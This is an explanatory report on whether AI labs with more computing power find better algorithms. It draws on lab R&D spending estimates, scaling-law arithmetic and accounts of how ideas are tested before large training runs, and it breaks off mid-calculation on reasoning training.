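# Experiment compute and algorithmic progress in AI labs

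## The argument and the terms it uses

AI labs, the companies and institutes that develop artificial intelligence, improve their models in two main ways. They can train a model with more computing power, or they can find better algorithms, meaning model designs and training methods that get more out of the same computing power. Researchers find better algorithms largely by experiment, and an experiment usually means training a model, which takes computing power. A lab with more computing power can therefore run more and larger experiments. Some researchers and executives conclude that such a lab will find better algorithms sooner, so that a lead in hardware produces a lead in algorithms.

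Others reply that the ideas behind modern AI took few resources to find and soon became common knowledge. The dispute bears on whether Chinese companies and developers of freely downloadable models can keep up with the largest American labs, and on whether export controls on chips slow a country's research as well as its training runs.

### Compute and its uses

Researchers call computing power "compute" and measure it in several ways. The total number of operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic that training consists of), measures the work done. Operations per second measure the capacity of the hardware. Researchers compare whole companies by the money they spend on chips. One H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a day at full speed comes to about 9 × 10^19 FLOP. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic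 Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, distinguishes total operations from hardware capacity because a new way of spreading a training run over many chips may need few operations to test but many chips at once.

A lab divides its compute among experiments, final training runs and serving users. In a typical experiment, researchers train two small models that differ in one component and compare the results. A final training run produces the model that the lab releases, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. Serving users, or inference, means running the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question.

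In practice, experiment compute is hard to separate from other kinds of compute. Published figures often give only "R&D compute", which combines experiments with final training runs, unreleased models and the production of synthetic data (training material generated by models). Labs also run finished models to help with research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a formal model of AI progress, therefore treats experiment compute and the inference compute used for research as separate inputs.

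### How researchers measure better algorithms

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. For example, GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The term is a little misleading, because many estimates also include gains from better training data. In an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Anson Ho suggests that data might account for most of the measured progress.

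An innovation's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, brought a gain of roughly 10 on some science and mathematics tests.

Researchers run an ablation to find out what one component of a model contributes. They remove or change the component, retrain the model and measure how much performance drops. The inventors of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, ran ablations on it. Barnett includes them in his estimate that inventing the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

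A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as compute, model size or data grows. Researchers obtain it by training a series of models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. The usual form is a power law,

L = a × C^(−b),

where L is the error, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the error by about 11 per cent, and the next tenfold increase would cut what remained by another 11 per cent. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that better designs and training methods have steeper scaling laws, which in this formula means a larger b. They also warn that such laws predict the general error better than they predict success at any particular task.

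### The arithmetic of effective compute

A better algorithm can do the work of a bigger budget. Researchers express this as effective compute:

effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute.

Suppose a lab has enough compute for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and finds an algorithm with a gain of 3. The run then produces a model as good as the one its old algorithm would have produced with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Gains from separate innovations multiply if the innovations do not interfere with each other, so a gain of 3 and a gain of 2 combine to a gain of 6. Innovations often do interfere, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which measured them one by one through ablations, reduces its combined total.

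The same multiplication shows how an innovation affects two competing labs. In this invented example, the larger lab has 10^26 FLOP, the smaller one has 10^25 FLOP, and the innovation has a gain of 3. The table lists effective compute in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Who uses the innovation | Larger lab | Smaller lab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Both labs | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| Only the smaller lab | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
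| Only the larger lab | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Both labs, but the gain is 6 at the larger lab's scale | 60 | 3 | 20 |

An innovation that helps both labs equally leaves the gap unchanged. To catch up, the smaller lab needs algorithms that its rival lacks, and if the gap is tenfold, those algorithms must give it a tenfold advantage. The bottom row describes a scale-dependent innovation, which is one whose gain changes with training compute. In this case, the gain grows as compute increases.

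The formula fits distillation badly. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it can bring a small model close to its teacher at a fraction of the cost. But as Ho points out in his essay for Epoch AI, it does not let a lab surpass the stronger model, whereas a real increase in compute would.

### The argument in five claims

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

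1. Finding better algorithms takes experiments. Theory seldom tells researchers which change to a model will help, so they have to try it. Barnett, most of whose results count against the argument, accepts this much.
2. Informative experiments take large amounts of compute. Many ideas look good in small models and fail in large ones. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, for this observation.
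3. Skill cannot fully replace experiments. A gifted researcher may choose better experiments but still has to run them. AI researchers made this point in interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, though they also thought that better design could draw much more insight from limited compute.
4. The resulting gains are worth most to those with the most compute. The usual example is the Transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run.
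5. Rivals do not learn the findings soon enough to cancel the lead. Knowledge passes between labs through papers, rumour, the study of released models and researchers who change employers. Economists call this spillover. A rival must still work out the details and train a new model, and meanwhile the leader moves on.

If small experiments were informative enough, or if talent could substitute for them, extra compute would lead to few more discoveries. If findings spread immediately, the larger lab would be paying for research that everyone uses. The claim about who gains most can hold even without secret discoveries. Every lab knows the Transformer, for example, but a lab that trains larger models gets more out of it, and an outsider who compares the two labs' results may credit the difference to better research.

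Cunningham and colleagues express the effect of extra compute on discovery as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If the elasticity of algorithmic improvement with respect to experiment compute were a constant 0.5, a lab with ten times the experiment compute would improve its algorithms about 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5). With an elasticity of 0.1, it would improve them only about 1.3 times as fast, and a modest spillover might cancel that advantage. One of the biggest unknowns Cunningham and colleagues list is how labs divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and inference.

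The following parts use lab budgets to check whether experiments are needed, testing practice to check whether they need to be large, and measurements of scale-dependent innovations to check the claim about who gains most. Later parts cover ideas from small teams, which challenge the need for large experiments, and then whether skill can replace experiments and how fast rivals catch up.

### Who makes the argument

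Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, gave an early statement of the argument in February 2024. While making a case for governing AI through control of chips, they mention in passing that more compute lets researchers "run more experiments to validate algorithmic ideas". This covers only the first part of the argument. Elsewhere, they address the last part by observing that the first groups to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, either had a good deal of compute or had large grants from organisations that did.

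Ho defends nearly the whole argument in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). He calls a lab "compute-poor" if it has about a tenth of the compute of frontier labs. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI fit this description, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. Ho considers three ways such a lab could catch up. It could innovate faster, but experiments need compute, and labs already spend most of their compute budgets on them. It could copy other labs, but the larger labs copy too. He finds training on the outputs of a rival's model more promising, and guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap by several times without closing it. He concludes that compute-poor labs probably cannot compete at the frontier, though he says he bases this on "pretty limited evidence".

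One of his reasons, which has little to do with experiments, is that the compute-rich labs also pay more and probably have the best researchers. If so, talent and compute both contributed to their discoveries, and their record alone is not enough to determine how much each mattered.

Meta has used the promise of compute to recruit that talent. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was hiring for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He told investors in the *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that the people joining would have "access to unparalleled compute". In a Facebook post that month, quoted in UKTIN's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg says first AI data supercluster will come online*, he promised "by far the greatest compute per researcher". According to Windows Central, he also said that recruits used to ask how large their remit would be and now wanted "the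 least number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs" (the chips used for AI).

A recruiting pitch is evidence of what researchers want, and they presumably want compute because they expect to get more done with it. It is weaker evidence that compute puts a lab ahead. A year later, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), of the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, described the frontier as "a two horse race" between OpenAI and Anthropic. Compute per researcher had not put Meta in front by then, though this does not refute Zuckerberg, whose first giant cluster was not due to start work until 2026. Compute per researcher also differs from total compute, since a lab can raise the ratio by employing fewer people, which does not increase the size of the largest experiment it can run.

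The early steps of the argument also appear in a separate debate, over whether AI systems that do AI research could set off runaway progress without new hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a shortage of compute the best objection to that scenario. The objection depends on the claim that no amount of thinking can replace experiments.

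### The opposing view

Critics argue that the most important algorithmic ideas have taken little compute to find, and that they spread between labs. On this view, compute determines how large a model a lab can train but has much less influence on how good its algorithms are. A small lab can develop some ideas with little compute, adopt the rest from other labs, and put the compute its rivals used to search for ideas into training.

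Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, provides the most direct evidence. He catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, leading open models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half of the innovations would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100 chips, or of the total operations used to train GPT-2. Either limit is far tighter than any faced by a lab that Ho would call compute-poor. Barnett infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

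Barnett's count covers only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that ideas hold at scale. It also gives every innovation the same weight, so half of the list could account for most of the value or very little of it. He leaves comparing the compute used to develop each innovation with its compute-equivalent gain to future work.

Critics can cite Sastry and colleagues themselves on how easily ideas spread. Only one user at a time can occupy a chip, but anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and withdrawing the paper does not undo the copies. DeepSeek is the standard example of a smaller lab close behind a larger one. Epoch AI estimates that its reasoning model R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's earlier o1. Scarce compute may even help, since it gives a lab reason to try risky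 ideas that could greatly reduce the compute it needs. Ho grants this, and Barnett expects that researchers under tight limits would turn to smaller experiments and to ideas that need less compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes innovations that help disproportionately at high compute from those that help at any scale. The more progress comes from the second kind, the better the prospects of a lab with few chips.

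Ho answers in Epoch AI's essay that Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. He acknowledges that these ideas may not have needed much compute in the first place, but finds it telling that compute-rich labs developed them. Experiment compute may not be the explanation, though, since the same companies could also afford to hire the people who had the ideas.

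## How much of a lab's compute goes to research

The available figures suggest that labs use several times as much compute on the work around a final training run as on the run itself. If they could find better algorithms with little compute, they would have little reason to use much for anything except training and serving their models. The figures come from press reports, company filings and outside estimates. Most cover R&D compute as a whole, so they only set an upper limit on experiment compute.

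### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced.

The total comes from reports by The Information and the New York Times on documents that OpenAI had shared with investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, amortised over "multiple years". Amortisation spreads a cost over several years of accounts, so OpenAI's actual outlay on research compute was probably higher than $1 billion. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It added this to the training compute because outsiders do not know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research. With a four-year period, the total would be $7 billion and the share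 of final runs about 7 per cent. With no adjustment, the total would be $4 billion and the share about 12 per cent.

OpenAI does not publish the cost of its training runs, so Epoch AI estimated them. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the rental price. It inferred a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and another analyst's estimate. It put the run at 90 to 165 days and the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of the three ranges give a cost of about $390 million, which is most of the $500 million. The lowest and highest values give $130 million and $1.2 billion. For other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it into dollars. Some of these estimates are very loose, such as the one for Sora Turbo, a video generator, which ranges from 10^24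 to 10^26 FLOP.

A lab pays for a training run months before it releases the model, so Epoch AI compared OpenAI's 2024 spending with the models OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025.

The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and Epoch AI warns against treating them as completely reliable. Later evidence is compatible with the estimate. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the blogger Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts and that the Financial Times verified them. TechSpot reports OpenAI's total research and development expense for 2024 as $7.81 billion. That figure includes salaries and other costs, and it is large enough to include $5 billion of compute. The broad conclusion would also hold if the runs cost twice as much as Epoch AI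 estimates, because they would still account for only a fifth of R&D compute.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI's 2024 spending might have been unusual. In January 2026, two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange and disclosed their spending on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated what the two companies' final runs cost and compared the results with OpenAI's. The dollar amounts in the last two rows were calculated from the paper's percentages.

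| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share for final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final training runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| All other R&D compute | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |

As in the OpenAI estimate, Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with models released one quarter later. They converted operations into dollars with the formula

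cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. The companies were assumed to use H800s, a version of the H100 with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million.

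Neither utilisation nor price is public. For most kinds of training, Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent and a price of $1.50 to $3. Across those ranges, the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of the time generating attempts and learns from the rewards for them. Their main text gives a range of 5 to 20 per cent, but their appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent. To combine the uncertainties, they ran 50,000 simulations with randomly drawn values. Each simulation applied one utilisation rate and one price to all models, so an error in either affects the estimated cost of every training run in the same direction and does not average out.

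The MiniMax result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. The company did not publish enough detail to estimate the model's training cost precisely. Denain and Wu's median estimate is $18 million, with a 90 per cent interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's R&D compute falls from 22.6 to 12.2 per cent, with an interval of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. The lower figure is an underestimate, because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts its experiments in the $141 million total. If a third of MiniMax's R&D compute went to Hailuo, which is roughly its share of the company's revenue, final runs would account for about 18 per cent of the R&D compute for the other models.

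For Z.ai, the error is probably in the opposite direction. Its disclosed figure covers fees to outside compute providers but not the cost of hardware it owns. Its true R&D compute may therefore be higher than the table shows, and the share used for final runs lower.

### What the rest of the money buys

At all three companies, the final runs of released models used less than half of R&D compute. The rest includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models, in proportions that nobody outside the companies knows. Generating synthetic data can take a great deal of compute without testing any idea, so the 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute that went to this other work can't all be counted as experiments.

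The percentages are also shares of spending, and they change somewhat if one counts operations instead. Engineers prepare a final run carefully and keep its chips busy for months, whereas experiments crash, need debugging and leave chips idle between runs while the lab goes on paying for them. If a lab spends 10 per cent of its R&D compute budget on final runs that achieve 30 per cent utilisation, and everything else achieves 15 per cent, the final runs perform about 18 per cent of the operations. Everything else then makes up 90 per cent of the spending but only 82 per cent of the operations. Spending is the better measure of what research costs a lab, since an idle chip is still unavailable for other work, but operations are better for comparison with Barnett's estimates of the compute behind individual innovations, which he gives in FLOP.

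### Whether followers need fewer experiments

If most of the cost of developing a model goes to finding out what works, a rival that learns the answer can avoid most of that cost, so high research spending does not necessarily favour the leader. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in their figures. A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, thanks to spillovers or simply to knowing that something is possible, and should be able to put a larger share of its R&D compute into final runs.

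MiniMax fits the prediction, with a share more than twice OpenAI's. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for distillation, which is independent evidence that MiniMax learned from a leader. Z.ai does not clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this little weight, because the behavior could have come from training on AI-generated text from the web.

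Estimates for three companies, with wide margins of error, cannot settle the question, and Denain and Wu do not claim that they do. Much of the difference between MiniMax and OpenAI comes from the uncertain estimate for Hailuo. The companies also make different products, and the OpenAI figure is for an earlier period. A follower that saves money on one set of experiments might also spend it on others, so the share of its compute going to research would be similar to the leader's.

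OpenAI's final training runs cost about 15 times as much as MiniMax's, while its other R&D compute cost about 41 times as much. Compared with Z.ai's spending, the ratios were about 18 and 24. OpenAI's spending lead was therefore larger in exploratory work than in final training, especially over MiniMax. Judging whether the extra exploration led to better algorithms would require comparing how good the resulting models were for the compute used to train them, which Denain and Wu did not do.

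### Research budgets since 2024

Research costs and the size of the final training run can move in opposite directions. GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Yet GPT-5 probably cost more to develop in total, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was about $5 billion in 2024 and was projected to reach about $9 billion in 2025.

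Labs train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers refine its behaviour and skills. Until about September 2024, post-training typically used only a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. In an illustration by Epoch AI, a lab that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

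OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and produced an even better model. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more training data, and more experiments than OpenAI had the compute or time for. Experiments on larger models are slower and cost more, and competitors were pressing OpenAI to release something. If this account is right, a shortage of experiment compute limited the size of the final run. However, Epoch AI is reconstructing the decision from outside the company, and OpenAI has other reasons to prefer smaller models, including that they cost less to serve.

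Total computing capacity has grown much faster than the size of training runs. OpenAI's computing power increased about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and a lab could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once with one million.

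Much of the new capacity serves users. The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to R&D fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that this spending reportedly totaled $16 billion in 2025, so R&D compute came to roughly $8 billion. Leaked accounts suggest a higher figure. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's R&D expense reached $19.18 billion in 2025, and that $10.59 billion of it went to Microsoft, its main cloud provider. If most of that payment was for compute, R&D's share of compute spending was more than half.

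OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to R&D, it would come to $25 billion, but the share could be different because it changed quickly between 2024 and 2025.

Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide better data. OpenAI's prospectus is not yet public. The company filed it confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and has since postponed its listing to 2027. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's AI division had the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025, including compute for both research and serving users.

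Anthropic has provided more information in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it made public on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the accounts to estimate how much compute the company kept for itself. It subtracts from the total compute cost the cost of serving paying customers and the most that free access to Claude could have cost. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Tom's Hardware's for Anthropic.

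| Company and period | All compute | R&D compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $5 billion | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at least $1.20 billion | at least 52% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least $5.93 billion | at least 66% |

The Anthropic figures include final training runs and the company's internal use of Claude, some of which is research by AI agents. They therefore cannot show whether experiments still use more compute than final training runs, as they did at OpenAI in 2024.

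Anthropic kept most of its compute for training, research and internal use, although it could presumably have sold more of it, at least in the short term. The company says customer demand exceeds its available compute, and it earned $16.3 billion in the half-year from the $2.4 billion of compute it used to serve customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023.

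### How Google rations compute

Even researchers at a compute-rich company may have trouble getting compute for an experiment. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind, its AI lab, shares the rest with products such as search.

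In *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, current and former employees describe the competition for the compute that remains. At Google Brain, one of the two labs that Google merged in 2023, researchers used to receive credits to spend on chips, whose internal price rose and fell with demand. Some pooled their credits, or used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but it shrinks when the company is training a large model. According to Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, one such training run in 2024 led the company to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work.

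Scarce compute also influences which ideas researchers try. Dai said those who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might improve the next version of Gemini, Google's main model. He wanted to work on visual reasoning, after Gemini failed to tell from a photograph who was winning a board game. He concluded he would not get the compute at Google and left to found a company, Elorian. Ioannis Antonoglou also left to start a company. He thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training, while he and his co-founder saw reinforcement learning as the next frontier.

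These accounts make it harder to infer a company's discoveries from its compute. A lab with ten times the compute may run many more variations on its current approach without trying ten times as many new ones. A start-up may also offer a researcher as much compute as a large company would. Google offered Anna Goldie more compute to stay, but she turned it down, and she says that her own company, which has raised $335 million, has obtained about as much as Google offered.

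Most of the researchers quoted had left to found or join start-ups, so they had reason to make independence sound attractive. Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving compute to its most important priorities. It may also be right to favour Gemini, since a small improvement to a widely used model can be worth more than a promising idea in another field. Still, the accounts establish that researchers at Google wanted to run more experiments than the company would give them compute for.

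### From spending to results

Heavy spending on experiments shows that labs value them, but the argument that compute produces better algorithms depends on how much a lab would gain from one more experiment. Total spending doesn't measure that gain, because the first experiments in a programme might produce nearly all of its value and the last ones very little.

The split of spending alone does not show why a lab spends as much as it does on research. Suppose that a lab divides a fixed budget between experiments, E, and one final run, T, and that its compute-equivalent gain is proportional to E^k. Its effective compute is then proportional to E^k × T, which is greatest when E = k × T. If OpenAI's split of roughly nine to one were the best choice in this model, k would be 9, and doubling the experiment budget would multiply the gain by 512, which is implausible. The model leaves out that a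 discovery also improves later models and that spending outside the final run covers more than experiments. A lab may also keep its final run small to save time or limit serving costs, or it might be spending too much on research.

Researchers who model AI progress therefore have to assume how much additional compute speeds it up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. The 0.45 is assumed rather than measured, and it implies that ten times the compute with the same labour would make progress about 2.8 times as fast.

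Surveys come closer to measuring the value of the last few experiments, though they record opinions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would trade to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute. This suggests they could imagine working with considerably less compute if they had good enough tools, but it does not show how many discoveries they would have missed without that compute.

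Direct evidence would have to come from the labs' own records, which they have commercial reasons to protect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

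## How a new idea is tested before a large training run

No lab publishes its full testing procedure, but research papers and interviews with engineers suggest a common sequence. Researchers try an idea on a small model and repeat the test to rule out chance. If the idea still looks good, they train models of several sizes, fit a scaling law and include the idea in a large trial run before using it in the final training run. The more often the small tests give wrong results, the more a lab loses by skipping the larger ones.

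### From a small test to the final run

Suppose a researcher wants to test a change to attention, the part of a Transformer that relates the words of a text to each other. The change has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1, but the researcher doesn't know this yet. To test it, the researcher trains one small model with the change and one without it (the baseline), then compares their errors on text that neither has seen.

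The comparison is fair only if the researcher tunes both models equally well. Tuning means finding good hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) and the batch size (how much text the model processes in each step). If the researcher tunes the new version carefully but leaves the baseline with old settings, some of the apparent gain will come from the tuning.

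Test results can also be misleading if the test text was in the training data, which for language models includes much of the internet. A change that only helps a model memorise can then look like an improvement. OpenAI's engineers discussed this problem in a video about GPT-4.5 and, according to excerpts in the web notes *GPT 4.5*, found that the company's own unpublished code made the best test.

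Then there is chance. Two models with the same design and settings end up with slightly different errors, because each starts from random numbers and usually sees its training text in a random order. A gain of 1.1 is hard to detect against this variation. If the error follows a power law with b = 0.05, the gain lowers it by only about 0.5 per cent, for instance from 3.000 to 2.986. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of s, the difference between the average of n runs with the change and n runs without it has a standard error of

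s × √(2/n).

With s = 0.01, one run of each kind gives a standard error of 0.014, which is as large as the effect. Eight runs of each kind reduce it to 0.005. The researcher can then detect the effect fairly reliably, but has to train 16 models instead of 2. Gains this small are worth finding. In the same video, an OpenAI engineer expected models to learn more efficiently from data through improvements of "10% here, 20% there".

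Repeats don't remove every false result. If a lab tests 100 useless ideas and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, about five will pass. The lab may catch them in the next stage, which also shows whether a real gain changes with scale. The researcher trains models of several sizes with and without the change and fits a scaling law to each set. Suppose the gain is 1.3 at 10^20 FLOP, 1.2 at 10^21 and 1.1 at 10^22. If the trend continues, the gain will be gone by 10^23. A researcher who had stopped after the first test would have recommended the change. Even with the fitted law, the trend may still not continue beyond the largest model tested.

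The idea must also work alongside other new ideas. In the ablations for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the gains from individual changes multiplied to 21.7×, but the changes together produced a gain of only 7.9×. A lab that tests ideas separately may therefore overestimate how much they will improve a model that combines them.

Before training GPT-4.5, OpenAI tested the combination under realistic conditions in what its engineers called "a number of very large de-risking runs". Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-written notes on the video, quotes them as saying that work began about a year before the final run. According to a secondhand account in Hamamoto's *Behind GPT-4.5* (2026), the team started from GPT-4's configuration, which it knew to be stable, added new elements one at a time and checked that each still helped as the scale grew.

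A large trial can expose unstable training and hardware problems, but some faults are too rare to appear before the final run. GPT-4.5 needed more chips than a single cluster could supply. Its training run crashed once every hundred or thousand steps, rarely enough that the engineers could have ignored the problem. They eventually traced it to a simple summing function in PyTorch, a widely used software library. This had been the team's least popular guess, and correcting the function also fixed several other problems that had seemed unrelated.

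Testing continues even in the final run. OpenAI's engineers made changes while GPT-4.5 was training, and some of these helped more than they had expected. They also said that about half the alarming signs they saw turned out to be harmless. Only a lab that trains at this scale gets this experience directly, and some of it concerns chips and software more than model design.

### What the sequence costs

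Suppose a large lab tests 100 ideas in runs that each use a thousandth of the compute of a frontier training run, 20 of them in runs that use a hundredth, and the best three in runs that use a tenth. Together, these tests use 0.6 times the compute of one frontier run. A lab with a tenth of that compute budget has only 0.06, which is not enough for even one of the largest tests. It could, however, carry out the same programme with every test ten times smaller.

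| Ideas tested | Size of each test, larger lab | Total | Size of each test, smaller lab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/1,000 | 0.1 | 1/10,000 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 1/100 | 0.2 | 1/1,000 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 0.3 | 1/100 | 0.03 |
| All stages | | 0.6 | | 0.06 |

The example leaves out repeated runs and the trial of all the changes together, which would add to the cost. It is cheap by the standards of the largest labs, since OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute in 2024 as on its final training runs.

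The smaller lab's final run would also be a tenth the size of the larger lab's. Each lab's largest tests would then be a tenth the size of its final run, and both labs would have tried the same number of ideas. If results carry over from one scale to another equally well at every size, the smaller lab learns as much about its models as the larger lab does about its own. It could also use its findings in a frontier-sized run if it later obtained the chips.

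The smaller lab could also run some of its tests at the same sizes as the larger lab but try fewer ideas. With the same compute, 0.06 of a frontier run, it could test 30 ideas at a thousandth of a frontier run and three at a hundredth. It would learn as much about each of those ideas as the larger lab does in its first two stages, but it would have to discard 70 of the 100 ideas without a test.

A test's value depends on whether its result holds at ten or a hundred times the scale. If some useful ideas show no benefit below a certain scale, a lab that can only run smaller tests will reject them and may never learn that it was wrong.

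### Why results fail at larger scale

Alex Paino said OpenAI's testing for GPT-4.5 showed that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The team was surprised by how differently parts of its work scaled. OpenAI has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell how often ideas fail in this way or how large a test must be to reveal the failure.

A change that improves small models may do little for larger ones. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) compared several changes to a training method across a range of amounts of compute. Better choices of batch size, learning rate and warm-up (the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero) greatly reduced the error of the smallest models but hardly helped the larger ones. Gradually lowering the learning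 rate during a run also reduced the error, and it continued to help as the models grew. A test on only the smallest models would have favoured both changes.

The opposite mistake is to reject an idea because it does nothing for a small model. Epoch AI gives two examples: reasoning training, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training. Ho thinks both would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2, although they became very important for models like GPT-4 and GPT-5. This is his judgement rather than an experimental result, but it is believable given how reasoning training works.

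In a common form of reasoning training, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever the successful attempts did differently from the failed ones. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to strengthen. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each problem and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^16.

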